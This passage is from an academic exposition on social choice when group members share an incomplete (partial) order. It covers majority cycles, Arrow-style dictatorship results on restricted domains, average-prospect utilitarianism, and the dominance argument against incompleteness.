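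Longer cycles are impossible as well. Suppose x beats y and y beats z somewhere in a cycle of four or more options. Either z beats x, which gives a cycle of three, or x beats z, so we can leave out y and get a shorter cycle. Repeating this always leads to a cycle of three.

In each triple, the option y is never first. This is a case of Amartya Sen's condition of *value restriction*, which requires that any three options include one that no one ranks first, one that no one ranks second, or one that no one ranks last. Monjardet's survey *Acyclic Domains of Linear Orders* (2009) states that, for rankings without ties, this condition is necessary and sufficient for majority voting never to produce a cycle. Sen published the condition in 1966. Benjamin Ward had proved an equivalent result in 1965, under which no three rankings may order some three options as x y z, y z x and z x y.

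A *Condorcet domain* is a set of rankings that can never lead to a majority cycle. Gao and Peng (2026), in *Coxeter Condorcet Domains*, describe these domains as both tools for social choice and combinatorial objects in their own right. According to Monjardet, Frey described the case of two unrelated chains, like the logicians and the ethicists, in 1971. In 1989, Chameni-Nembua showed that the completions of any width-two order form a certain kind of lattice, and that every lattice of this kind is a Condorcet domain. A Condorcet domain is *closed* if it also contains the majority ranking of any odd number of its members. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing Property* (2015) characterises closed domains. The completions of a width-two order form a closed domain, as the hiring example illustrates.

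With an even number of voters, ties can leave some pairs unranked. If Ann has the ranking x y z and Ben has z x y, they agree only that x is better than y, and the majority relation leaves z unranked against both. The group can rank such pairs by adding one fixed completion of the shared order to the votes, as if an extra person had submitted it. The number of votes is then odd, so there is no cycle, and a unanimous group still outvotes the extra ballot. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, describe a similar use of "phantom voters" for another kind of restricted preference.

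So if the shared order has width two, majority voting, with the extra ballot if needed, satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the one that lets people submit any ranking.

### Three options that no one has to rank

Suppose the shared order leaves x, y and z all unranked against each other. Then its completions include all six orders of the three. To get x y z, for example, we add the judgements that x is above y and y is above z. These could create a cycle only if the shared order already ranked one of the three above another, which it doesn't. Szpilrajn's theorem then lets us extend the result to a complete order. The same method works for the other five orders.

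If the shared order leaves x, y and z mutually incomparable, three voters can have the rankings x y z, y z x and z x y, which produce a majority cycle. Majority voting avoids cycles for every combination of completions exactly when the shared order has width at most two, meaning that no three alternatives are mutually incomparable.

Independence makes the group's ranking of x, y and z depend only on how people rank those three, and people can rank them in any way. Le Breton and Weymark note that Arrow's theorem also holds when individual rankings have no ties. Any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence therefore has a dictator on x, y and z.

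Majority cycles are possible when decision makers share a partial order, but they may be unlikely. In 1974, Peter Fishburn showed that they can occur even when every completion of a partial order receives exactly one vote. Gupta (2026), in *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*, counts the partial orders for which this happens, treating two orders as the same if they differ only in the names of the options. There are five on nine options and 478,632,938 on fourteen, which is only about one in 2,800 of all partial orders on fourteen options.

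We can infer little about a real group from these figures, because its members may not be spread evenly over the completions. Suppose there are only three options, x, y and z, and the shared order ranks none of them above another. If one person votes for each of the six possible rankings, every pair is tied. If three more people vote x y z, y z x and z x y, they break all three ties and create a cycle.

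### A dictator for each part of the ranking

A dictator over three options need not be a dictator over all the options. Suppose there are six options, and everyone ranks each of a, b and c above each of d, e and f, but the shared order includes no other comparisons. Ann decides the order of a, b and c, and Ben decides the order of d, e and f. The group ranking is Ann's order of the first three followed by Ben's order of the last three.

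This rule always gives a complete and transitive ranking. It respects unanimous preferences, because if everyone prefers one candidate to another, so does whoever decides that pair. It also satisfies independence, because only one person's view of each pair counts. Yet no one is a dictator, because Ann doesn't control how d and e are ranked, and Ben doesn't control how a and b are ranked. Le Breton and Weymark make the same point with two separate triples, each with a "local" dictator.

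This is only a small improvement over an ordinary dictatorship. If there is one job and all six candidates are available, Ann alone decides who gets it, and Ben's power matters only if a, b and c all drop out. The arrangement is more attractive when each part of the ranking is used for a separate decision, such as whom to hire and whom to invite for next year.

Any shared order divides in this way into one or more blocks, stacked one above another. To find them, we connect each pair of options that the shared order leaves unranked, then put two options in the same block if a chain of connections joins them. Gupta notes that every completion lists the blocks in the same sequence and that no majority cycle can cross from one block to another. A group can therefore use a different rule for each block. For example, it could vote by majority within every block of width two or less and appoint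 someone to decide within the others.

### When one person must decide everything

If the parts of the ranking overlap enough, their dictators have to be the same person. Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite (1979), in *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous*, developed the condition that Le Breton and Weymark use throughout their survey. It has two ingredients:

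- A *free triple* is a set of three options that each person may rank in any way. For completions of a shared order, this means three options that are all unranked against each other.
- Two pairs of options are *connected* if a sequence of free triples leads from one pair to the other, with each triple sharing two options with the next.

Suppose everyone has the same set of permissible rankings, there are at least two pairs on which they may disagree, and all such pairs are connected. Then every rule that satisfies unanimity and independence has a dictator.

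The proof starts from Arrow's theorem, which gives a dictator on each free triple. If Ann were the dictator on one triple and Ben on another that also contained x and y, the group would have to follow both when they disagreed about x and y, which is impossible. So neighbouring triples have the same dictator, and following the sequence of triples shows that this person is the dictator for every pair on which people may disagree. Everyone agrees on the remaining pairs, so by unanimity the group agrees with the dictator there too.

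Suppose there are four options and the only shared judgement is that a is better than d. The free triples are {a, b, c} and {b, c, d}. Because they share b and c, the same person must decide both, and that person is a dictator. With six candidates, the two triples had no options in common, so the proof couldn't show that the same person decides both.

Unconnected triples don't always leave room for two dictators, however. Suppose that a and b are both above d and e, and that c is unranked against all four. The shared order doesn't rank a against b or d against e. The free triples {a, b, c} and {c, d, e} have only c in common. If Ann were the dictator on the first and Ben on the second, they could submit these rankings:

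- Ann: c, a, b, d, e
- Ben: a, b, d, e, c

The group would have to put c above a because Ann does, a above d because everyone does, and d above c because Ben does. This is a cycle, so one person must decide both triples. The connected-pairs condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a dictatorship. Le Breton and Weymark show this too, with an example in which people can be indifferent between some options.

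Decision makers can also share a little power when there is a single free triple. Let a, b and c be unranked against each other, and let d be below a and b but unranked against c. Ann decides the order of a, b and c. The group puts d above c if everyone does, and otherwise puts c above d. A cycle would require the group to put d above c, and c above a or b. But if the group puts d above c, then so does Ann. Since she has a and b above d, she also has them above c, and the group follows her. The rule therefore meets Arrow's conditions without a dictator, although the others have a say only when Ann puts d above c.

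Kalai and Muller (1977), in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Nondictatorial Social Welfare Functions and Nonmanipulable Voting Procedures*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for a nondictatorial rule to exist when neither the individual rankings nor the group's have ties. They ask which judgements a person can be *decisive* for, meaning that the group makes the judgement whenever that person does. Being decisive for one judgement can imply being decisive for another. If Ann is decisive for x over y, and the rankings x y z and y z x are both permissible, she may submit x y z while everyone else submits y z x. The group then puts x above y because Ann does, and y above z by unanimity, so it must put x above z even though everyone else prefers z to x. By independence, Ann is therefore decisive for x over z.

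A rule without a dictator exists exactly when some set of judgements is closed under all implications of this kind, includes every pair on which everyone must agree, and includes some but not all of the judgements on the remaining pairs. In the previous example, the set for Ann contains every judgement except "d is above c".

Kalai and Muller also prove that a set of permissible rankings allows a rule without a dictator for two people if and only if it allows one for any larger number. The same condition determines whether there is a voting procedure without a dictator that no one can manipulate by submitting a false ranking. For this result, they assume that everyone must submit a permissible ranking and that removing losing options doesn't change the winner.

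### Why the number of agreed pairs is a poor guide

One might expect the impossibility to fade as people agree on more pairs. These three shared orders on six options, which have 15 pairs between them, show that it need not:

| Shared order | Agreed pairs | Possible rankings | Rules that satisfy unanimity and independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a above b above c; separately, d above e above f | 6 | 20 | Include majority voting |
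| a, b and c all above d, e and f | 9 | 36 | Need a dictator on each triple, but not the same one |
| a, b and c all above d; d above e above f | 12 | 6 | Always have one dictator |

The group with the most agreement is the only one that must have a dictator. Its members disagree about only three pairs of options, but those pairs form a free triple, meaning three options that are all unranked against each other. The group with the least agreement disagrees about nine pairs, but has no free triple.

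Majority voting can work even when people agree on no pair. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each person has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. Nobody ranks the middle one of any three options last, so value restriction holds. But one person may always prefer the lower rate and another the higher, so no judgement is common to all the permissible rankings. With six options, there are 32 single-peaked rankings. These people share a restriction on how each person's judgements can combine, which a partial order over the options can't express.

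### When everyone agrees that more is better

Economists often assume everyone agrees that more of every good is better. If the options are bundles of two public goods, such as parks and libraries, this is the same score-by-score comparison that Ann and Ben used for safety and speed. People may disagree about any pair that this comparison leaves unranked.

Economists usually also assume that preferences are continuous and *convex*, where convexity means that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. Convexity removes some free triples. For example, (2,2) is halfway between (1,3) and (3,1), so no one can rank it strictly below both. But people can still rank (1,4), (2,2) and (4,1) in any order, because (2,2) has less of both goods than (2.5,2.5), the halfway point between the other two.

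Enough free triples remain to force a dictatorship. Kalai and colleagues proved this for three or more public goods. Le Breton and Weymark sketch a proof for two, and also describe Donald Campbell's argument for bundles that contain some of each good. His argument uses curves that slope downwards and bend towards the origin, like the one through (1,4), (2,2) and (4,1). Any three points on such a curve form a free triple, so each curve has a dictator. If two curves cross, taking the higher of the two at each point gives a third curve that shares many points with each of them, so all three must have the same dictator. If two curves don't cross, we can find another that crosses both, so they also have the same dictator. One person therefore decides every pair on which people may disagree.

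The result changes if everyone compares bundles by a weighted sum of two goods. In the safety and speed example, this means each person puts weight w on safety and 1 − w on speed. As before, each choice between a safer design and a faster one has a break-even weight, above which people prefer the safer one. With an odd number of people, the person with the median weight is always on the side of the majority or exactly at the break-even point. The group can adopt that person's ranking, which is complete and transitive. The rule has no dictator, because the others can change whose weight is the median. Le Breton and Weymark report that it satisfies all of Arrow's axioms on this domain. For an even number of people, they add a fixed rule for choosing between the two middle positions.

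This solution fails with three goods. Suppose designs also get a score for comfort, and the options are x = (1,0,0), y = (0,1,0) and z = (0,0,1). Each option's value is then the weight on the quality it has.

| | Weight on safety | Weight on speed | Weight on comfort | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | x, y, z |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | y, z, x |
| Cara | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | z, x, y |

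The majority cycle also occurs here. Kalai and colleagues proved that with three or more goods, all pairs on which people with such preferences may disagree are connected, so every rule that satisfies unanimity and independence has a dictator.

A later version of Le Breton and Weymark's survey, quoted in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017), concludes that economic restrictions are not a satisfactory way to avoid the impossibility unless the options lie on a line and everyone has single-peaked preferences. The rule for two weighted goods is close to this exception because people's preferences differ in only one number. Brandl and Brandt instead avoid the impossibility by allowing mixtures of options and no longer requiring preferences to be transitive.

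## Can a shared order weigh one person's gain against another's loss?

Most group decisions leave some people better off and others worse off. If a policy helps Ann and hurts Ben, a planner can't use the Pareto principles alone to decide on it, because Ann and Ben disagree about it. The planner has to compare her gain with his loss. In most of the earlier examples everyone received the same outcome, so sharing an order did not require comparing Ann's position with Ben's. Here we also assume that a value on the shared scale stands for the same level of well-being whoever has it. Ann is then at least as well off as Ben exactly when her value is at least as high as his. If their values are unranked, neither is at least as well off as the other.

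### Comparing levels

This is an assumption about the planner's information, not about what anyone prefers. Suppose two policies give Ann and Ben these values:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Policy x | 5 | 2 |
| Policy y | 4 | 3 |

If the numbers record only each person's own ranking, we can replace Ben's 2 and 3 with 12 and 13 and lose no information. But the replacement moves Ben's numbers from below Ann's to above them, so we can't use the numbers to tell which of them is worse off.

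If levels are comparable, we may relabel the scale only by applying the same increasing function to both people's numbers. Squaring them gives Ann 25 and Ben 4 under policy x, and Ann 16 and Ben 9 under policy y. Ben is still worse off than Ann under both policies, and better off under y than under x. But the totals change from 7 under each policy to 29 under x and 25 under y. So with comparable levels we can tell who is worse off, but not whether Ann's loss from switching to y is larger than Ben's gain.

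Amartya Sen made such assumptions explicit in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He showed that Arrow's impossibility remains even if we can measure the strength of each person's preferences, as long as we can't compare one person with another. We can avoid it if we can compare people's utility levels. The *maximin* rule ranks policies by the level of the worst-off person, and *leximin* does the same but breaks ties by looking at the next worst off, and so on. Both rules pick policy y here and give a complete ranking without a dictator. Their ranking of any two policies depends only on people's levels under those two.

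These rules can fail when the order doesn't rank every pair of lives. Say we score each life on health and free time and compare lives score by score. If Ann has (3,1) and Ben has (1,3), neither is worse off than the other, so maximin has no lowest level to use.

The planner can still make some comparisons between people. Suppose a policy would move Ann from (3,1) to (1,4) and Ben from (1,3) to (4,1). Each person's new life is unranked against the old one. But if the planner treats people alike, swapping their original lives would make no difference, and the policy gives each of them a better life than the swap would. The policy is therefore an improvement, although it is better for neither of them. This conflicts with the view that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) credit Jacob Nebel with a puzzle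 of this form and agree with him that we should give up that view.

The planner can make more comparisons if she knows more about how the scores trade off. Suppose every reasonable completion puts some weight w on health and 1 − w on free time. Ann's (3,1) is then worth 1 + 2w and Ben's (1,3) is worth 3 − 2w. These values average 2, so the worse-off person never has more than 2. Giving both people (2,2), which is worth 2 under every weighting, is therefore always at least as good by maximin. If only levels are comparable, completions that rank (2,2) below both original lives are also reasonable, so the planner can't draw this conclusion.

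In *Risky social choice with incomplete or noisy interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2013), Marcus Pivato uses a single preference over lotteries that covers all the mental and physical states a person could be in. Comparing Ann with Ben then means comparing her state with his. The preference may be incomplete, or it may be complete but unknown to the planner, who treats it as random. Pivato derives a utilitarian rule in both cases.

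### A theorem for one shared preorder

David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas proved a more general result in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (2020). The population is finite. A *prospect* is a lottery over lives for one person, and a social lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes that give everyone a life. The starting point is one preorder on prospects, which is the same for everyone and can have gaps. The group's preorder on social lotteries has to meet three conditions:

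- Anteriority: if two social lotteries give each person the same prospect, they are equally good.
- Reduction to Prospects: if two social lotteries guarantee that everyone has the same life as everyone else, the group ranks them as the shared preorder ranks the prospects they give each person.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: if a social lottery is a mixture of two others, exchanging people's positions in one of the two makes the mixture neither better nor worse.

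For any shared preorder, exactly one group preorder meets all three. It ranks social lotteries by people's average prospect. With n people, if person i has prospect Pᵢ under one lottery and Qᵢ under another,

the first is at least as good as the second ⇔ (P₁ + … + Pₙ)/n is at least as good as (Q₁ + … + Qₙ)/n in the shared preorder.

The average prospect is what someone would face with an equal chance of being each member of the group. The theorem's only technical requirement is that the social lotteries include the mixtures and exchanges that the proof uses. The shared preorder doesn't have to be complete or continuous, or to satisfy independence.

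For two people, the proof has three steps:

1. Any social lottery L is a half-and-half mixture of L with itself. By Two-Stage Anonymity, we can exchange Ann and Ben in one half. L is therefore as good as an even mixture of L and its mirror image.
2. In this mixture, Ann and Ben both face the average of their original prospects. By Anteriority, it is as good as a lottery that draws one life from the average prospect and gives it to both of them.
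3. We do the same for the other social lottery. By Reduction to Prospects, the group then ranks the two results as the shared preorder ranks the average prospects.

With more people, we mix all the rearrangements in equal shares. Conversely, ranking by the average prospect meets the conditions, because exchanging people doesn't change the average, and when everyone has the same prospect, that prospect is the average.

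Suppose the shared preorder does not rank life a against life b, and let (a,b) be the outcome in which Ann has a and Ben has b.

| Outcome | Average prospect |
|---|---|
| (a,a) | a for certain |
| (b,b) | b for certain |
| (a,b) | Even chance of a or b |
| (b,a) | Even chance of a or b |

Neither Ann nor Ben can rank a against b, but the outcomes (a,b) and (b,a) are equally good because Ben's change from b to a offsets Ann's change from a to b. But (a,a) and (b,b) are unranked, because ranking them requires comparing a with b. If the shared preorder satisfies independence, (a,b) is also unranked against both (a,a) and (b,b).

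Reduction to Prospects prevents the planner from filling a shared gap when everyone would have the same life. The conditions that McCarthy and colleagues imposed in their work on infinite populations allowed the planner to do so.

### Adding up gains and losses

If a set U of utility functions represents the shared preorder, we can compare average prospects by adding up people's expected utilities under each function in U. A change is an improvement if the total rises under at least one function and falls under none. For lives scored on health and free time, we can add up people's scores on each before applying the weights. In each case below, Ann gains 3 in health.

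| Ben's change | Total change | Any weight on health from 0 to 1 | Weights from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2,0) | (1,0) | Better | Better |
| (−1,−1) | (2,−1) | Unranked | Better |
| (−1,−2) | (2,−2) | Unranked | Unranked |

In the first row, both changes are in health, so a planner can weigh Ann's gain against Ben's loss even if the shared order doesn't settle how to trade health for time. In the second row, the total is worth 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1, which is positive when w, the weight on health, is above one third. The planner can approve the change if everyone accepts at least that much weight on health.

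This is much stronger than Harsanyi's theorem for incomplete preferences, which lets the planner choose a weight and a function in U separately for each person. A planner could then value Ann's 3 points of health at 0.1 each and Ben's 2 points at 0.9 each, and reject the change in the first row. Here the planner must apply the same function to both people and count them equally.

The theorem also covers rules that don't add anything up. If the shared preorder ranks prospects by the worst life they might lead to, the group ranks outcomes by the life of the worst-off person, which is the maximin rule. How the group treats inequality between people therefore depends on how the shared preorder treats risk for one person.

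Egalitarians can object to two of the conditions. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Ben either two good lives or two bad ones, and another decides which of them gets a good life and which a bad one. Anteriority implies that the two lotteries are equally good because each person has an even chance of a good life in both, although only the first guarantees equality. Two-Stage Anonymity implies that tossing a coin for a single good life is no better than giving it to Ann. Someone who thinks the toss is fairer has to reject this condition or count the fairness of the procedure as part of each person's life.

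### Opaque sweetening

The theorem leads to a puzzle about gaps that philosophers first discussed for one person. Caspar Hare called it *opaque sweetening* in *Take the Sugar* (2010). Suppose Ann can't rank lives a and b, and still can't when one of them improves slightly, to a⁺ or b⁺. She can choose between two gambles on the same fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | a | b |
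| Sweetened gamble | b⁺ | a⁺ |

The sweetened gamble offers the same chances as the plain one, but of better lives. It is better by *stochastic dominance*, on which one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of goodness and more likely to reach at least one. But however the coin lands, Ann will not prefer the life she gets from the sweetened gamble to the one the plain gamble would have given her. Some philosophers conclude that she may take either gamble.

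Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that Ann should prefer the sweetened gamble. They consider the objection that she would have no preference for it if she knew how the coin had landed, so she may adopt that attitude now. They reply with two other gambles, one that pays a⁺ on heads and a on tails, and one that pays a on heads and a⁺ on tails. Ann will prefer one of these once she knows the result, but beforehand she should be indifferent. So she can't always adopt her better-informed attitude in advance.

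Another argument starts from the reasons behind the gap. Suppose a is a career in law, which pays better, b is a career in poetry, which is more fulfilling, and the sweetened version of each pays an extra dollar. The original and sweetened gambles offer the same chance of the more fulfilling career, so fulfilment favours neither, but the sweetened gamble offers more money. Every consideration Ann cares about is therefore either neutral or favours the sweetened gamble. I think this argument would convince only a reader who already accepts averages, but the reply about better-informed attitudes doesn't depend on averages.

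### The argument against gaps

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears turn the puzzle into an argument about groups by giving the two lives to two people. *Share the Sugar* is an early version of *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, and both rest on Negative Dominance and a weak Pareto principle for prospects. Under Negative Dominance, one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Any outcome of the first can be compared with any outcome of the second, so the principle doesn't conflict with stochastic dominance in Hare's case, where a⁺ is better than a.

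Tarsney and colleagues call the Pareto principle *Personal Good*. It applies only if each possible person is as likely to exist under one lottery as under the other. The first lottery is at least as good overall if everyone's prospect under it is at least as good by stochastic dominance, and strictly better if someone's prospect is also strictly better. The principle doesn't assume expected utility or any particular attitude to risk.

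The early version adds three auxiliary assumptions:

- Richness: the ranking covers every way of assigning lives to a finite set of people, and every lottery over finitely many outcomes.
- Incomparability Transmission: if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two lives are unranked, so are the outcomes.
- Small Improvements: if an outcome is unranked against two others, we can make it slightly better or slightly worse for one person and leave it unranked against both.

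Now let a and b be unranked lives, and compare these lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | (a,b) | (b,a) |
| Second lottery | (a⁺,a) | (b,b) |

Each outcome of the first lottery, (a,b) or (b,a), differs from both (a,a) and (b,b) in only one person's life, so Incomparability Transmission implies that it is unranked against both. Small Improvements lets us improve Ann's life in (a,a) from a to a⁺ and keep the result unranked against (a,b) and (b,a). (If only a slight worsening is possible, a similar argument works.) The second lottery gives an even chance of this improved outcome or (b,b). Neither is better than any outcome of the first lottery, so Negative Dominance implies that the second lottery isn't better. But Personal Good implies that it is better, because Ann's prospect has improved from an even chance of a or b to an even chance of a⁺ or b, and Ben's is unchanged.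 The assumptions are therefore inconsistent if any two lives are unranked.

The earlier example of careers in law and music improved the unequal outcomes instead, comparing a toss between (a,a) and (b,b) with one between (a⁺,b) and (b,a⁺). That version also answers the objection that equal outcomes are better. The lottery with better prospects now has the less equal outcomes, so on that view it is even harder to find one of its outcomes that is better than (a,a) or (b,b).

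Avoiding the conflict by ranking (a⁺,a) above (a,b), because it is better for Ann and not worse for Ben, relies on reasoning that leads to a cycle with three people. Among (a⁺,b,a), (a,a⁺,b) and (b,a,a⁺), the first is better than the second for Ann, the second is better than the third for Ben, and the third is better than the first for Cara. In each comparison, the lives of the other two people are unranked. Francis and Gustafsson use the same pattern for one person, with three states of the world in place of three people.

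The average-prospect rule conflicts with Negative Dominance in the same way. Under the first lottery, the average prospect is an even chance of a or b. Under the second, it is a quarter chance of a⁺, a quarter chance of a and a half chance of b, which is better by stochastic dominance. If the shared preorder also satisfies independence, the rule leaves each outcome of one lottery unranked against each outcome of the other. So anyone who combines the rule with independence, stochastic dominance and a shared gap has to reject Negative Dominance.

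### Populations and lotteries

If b stands for not existing, the argument also applies to the view that adding a person with some kind of life can make an outcome neither better, worse nor equal. We can also replace Ann and Ben with two groups, and a and b with two distributions of lives. For example, one distribution might give everyone in a group a modestly good life, and the other might give half of them excellent lives and the rest mediocre ones. The same contradiction follows if exchanging one distribution for the other always produces unranked outcomes, whatever happens to people outside the group.

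Even if all outcomes were ranked, some pairs of lotteries could remain unranked, for example because people accept several attitudes to risk. Tarsney and colleagues argue that many of these pairs would be ranked too. They assume stochastic dominance, transitivity and *Substitution*, the principle that for any outcome and any large enough group of people, there is an equally good outcome in which those people live.

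Suppose a fair coin gives outcome o on heads and p on tails. By Substitution, we can replace p with an equally good outcome that involves entirely different people. No one now exists under both heads and tails, so we can move everyone from the tails outcome into the heads outcome. Each person still has a half chance of existing with the same life, so by Personal Good the lottery is as good as before. It now gives one large population on heads and no one on tails. If we do this to two lotteries, comparing them reduces to comparing two large populations, which the complete ranking of outcomes already covers. The proof works for all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

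Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, keep independence and represent the group's preference by a set of utility functions. They add a Pareto principle for prospects and some basic axioms, and derive a rule with a set of *critical levels*. A critical level is the well-being at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. If they also assume Negative Dominance, the set reduces to a single level.

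In a simplified example, the critical levels run from 1 to 3, and adding a person at level 2 contributes 2 − c for each critical level c. Compare adding that person for certain with a coin toss that adds either two people at level 2.1 or no one. The toss has an expected value of 2.1 − c, so it is better than the certain addition at every critical level. But adding no one is worth 0, which is less than 2 − c when c is below 2 and more when c is above 2. Adding two people is worth 4.2 − 2c, which is more than 2 − c only when c is below 2.2. The toss is therefore better than the certain addition even though both of its outcomes are unranked against it, which violates Negative Dominance.

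### Accepting completeness or rejecting Personal Good

Someone convinced by both main principles can conclude that the shared order has no gaps. Ann's careers in law and music would then have a ranking, even if no one knows what it is. Tarsney and colleagues present their results mainly as an argument for this conclusion, but they acknowledge that it can seem backwards to use principles about lotteries to settle whether one life is better than another, since that looks like a more basic question than how to rank lotteries.

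They also show that the two principles conflict in some infinite cases even when there are no gaps. The first few rows and columns of one such lottery look like this, with a dash for people who don't exist:

| | State 1 (probability 1/3) | State 2 (2/9) | State 3 (4/27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Next 2 people | – | −1 each | 1 each |
| Next 4 people | – | – | −1 each |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

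The pattern continues forever, with each new group twice as large as the last. Anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a life worth 1 and a one-third chance of a life worth −1. A second lottery reverses every sign, so everyone's prospects are worse but the total is always 1. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better. But if an outcome's value is its total well-being, Negative Dominance implies that the first lottery can't be better. At least one principle therefore has exceptions, which weakens the case for relying on both to eliminate gaps in finite cases.

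One can avoid the problem by rejecting Personal Good. Egalitarians who care about how equal the actual outcome is already have a reason to reject it, as they do with Anteriority. One can also doubt that a chance of a good life benefits a person who ends up with a bad one. But neither objection has much to do with gaps. Tarsney and colleagues add that we can adapt the example so that the outcomes of the lottery favoured by Personal Good are at least as equal as the alternative's.

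### Rejecting Negative Dominance or independence

Those who want to keep gaps have a more direct reason to reject Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss has an expected salary of $150,000 and 30 expected days of holiday. Someone who values both linearly should prefer the certain job, even if they can't rank it against either package in the toss. Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance gives too much importance to overall rankings and too little to the considerations behind them.

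Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker replacement. It requires only that, on every admissible completion, the better lottery has some outcome that is better than some outcome of the other. That outcome can differ between completions. In their main example, if a completion ranks a at least as high as b, then (a⁺,a) is better than both (a,b) and (b,a). If it ranks b above a, then (b,b) is better than both. They conjecture that the weaker principle is consistent with their other assumptions in finite cases.

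This reply suits people who see gaps in the order as vagueness between completions. It is harder to accept for those who think Ann may defer to her better-informed self in Hare's puzzle, because their view implies Negative Dominance. Giving up Negative Dominance seems the most reasonable choice for a group that shares a partial order, because it lets the planner act on improvements in people's prospects without deciding which of two unranked lives is better.

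*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) explores the opposite choice for one decision maker, keeping Negative Dominance and weakening independence. A consumer can't rank keeping what she has against either of two trades. In one she gains four apples and loses two oranges, and in the other she loses two apples and gains four oranges. A fair toss between the trades has an expected gain of one apple and one orange. If she values lotteries by their expected amounts, she should prefer the toss to keeping what she has, although she doesn't prefer either trade to keeping what she has.

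Lederman argues that the expected amounts leave out which gains and losses occur together. A toss between gaining four of both fruits and losing two of both has the same expected amounts, but it is a very different gamble. The conflict depends on the assumption that two options can both be unranked against the consumer's holdings even when an option halfway between them is better. Lederman proves that, under this assumption, a theory with Negative Dominance, stochastic dominance and a weaker form of independence is consistent.

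The example also applies to two people if the apples stand for Ann's well-being and the oranges for Ben's. If the planner can't compare the two, the planner can't rank a gain of 4 for one and a loss of 2 for the other against no change. But tossing a coin to decide who gains and who loses gives each an expected gain of 1, so the planner faces the same problem as the consumer. The problem disappears if Ann's and Ben's well-being are fully comparable and the planner adds them up, because a gain of 4 then outweighs a loss of 2 however the coin lands.

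Weakening independence doesn't answer the argument about lives a and b, because that argument doesn't assume independence. Personal Good requires only stochastic dominance for each person. Tarsney and colleagues note that Lederman's consistency result in effect assumes a complete ranking of each person's lives, and that, under Tarsney and colleagues' further assumptions, the result fails if those lives can be unranked.

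### From impartiality to gaps

With infinitely many people, treating everyone impartially can require leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked. Jeremy Goodman and Harvey Lederman study this setting in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024). *Permutation invariance* means that rearranging the people in two outcomes in the same way doesn't change how the outcomes are ranked. A short argument shows that permutation invariance conflicts with completeness.

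Number the people 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give each a well-being of 0 or 1:

| | Who has 1 |
|---|---|
| Outcome x | Everyone with an odd number |
| Outcome y | Everyone with an even number, except person 0 |
| Outcome y⁺ | Everyone with an even number |

Swapping person 1 with person 2, person 3 with person 4, and so on turns x into y and y into x. If x were better than y, permutation invariance would make y better than x, so they must be equally good or unranked. Swapping person 0 with person 1, person 2 with person 3, and so on shows the same for x and y⁺. If the ranking were complete, x would be equally as good as both y and y⁺, so by transitivity y and y⁺ would be equally good. But y⁺ is better than y by the Pareto principle, because it is better for person 0 and the same for everyone else. So the ranking must be incomplete, even though everyone's well-being is on one completely ordered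 scale.

Goodman and Lederman identify the most complete ranking that satisfies permutation invariance, a strong Pareto principle and one further axiom. Tarsney and colleagues cite other results showing that, under fairly weak assumptions, no complete ranking of infinite populations has a finite description, so no one could state or apply one.

The argument from impartiality doesn't apply to finite groups, because adding up comparable numbers ranks all finite outcomes, respects every improvement and treats everyone alike. If Ann, Ben and a finite number of others share an order with gaps, the gaps must come from the lives they are comparing or from how the planner combines them.

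## How can a group choose when the shared order is silent?

When a shared order leaves several maximal options, one person can take any of them, but a group needs a procedure for its members to choose the same one. Some procedures use only the shared order, while others require further judgements from the members, and each can fail in a different way.

### Narrowing the set

Suppose three designs score (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4) on safety and speed. All three are maximal. With weight w on safety and 1 − w on speed, they are worth 10w, 10 − 10w and 4. For every w, at least one of the first two is worth 5 or more, so no weight makes (4,4) the best design.

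Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argues that a rational person should therefore reject (4,4). He calls an option *E-admissible* (E for "expectation") if it has the highest expected utility under at least one pair of probability and utility functions the person accepts. Seidenfeld applied a similar test to the team of two medical experts, but Levi also allows averages of the accepted probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, give axioms for choosing by E-admissibility.

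If the third design scored (6,6) instead, it would be best for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. But every pair of designs is unranked on both menus, so anyone who looks only for maximal options treats the menus alike. Levi uses a similar pair of menus to argue that maximality ignores relevant information. He notes that the maximal options are those that come first in some completion of the pairwise judgements, including completions that no weighted sum can produce. For example, ranking the designs by their lower score puts (4,4) first. To apply Levi's test, a group has to share a set of utility functions or a preference over lotteries, not just an order on the options it faces.

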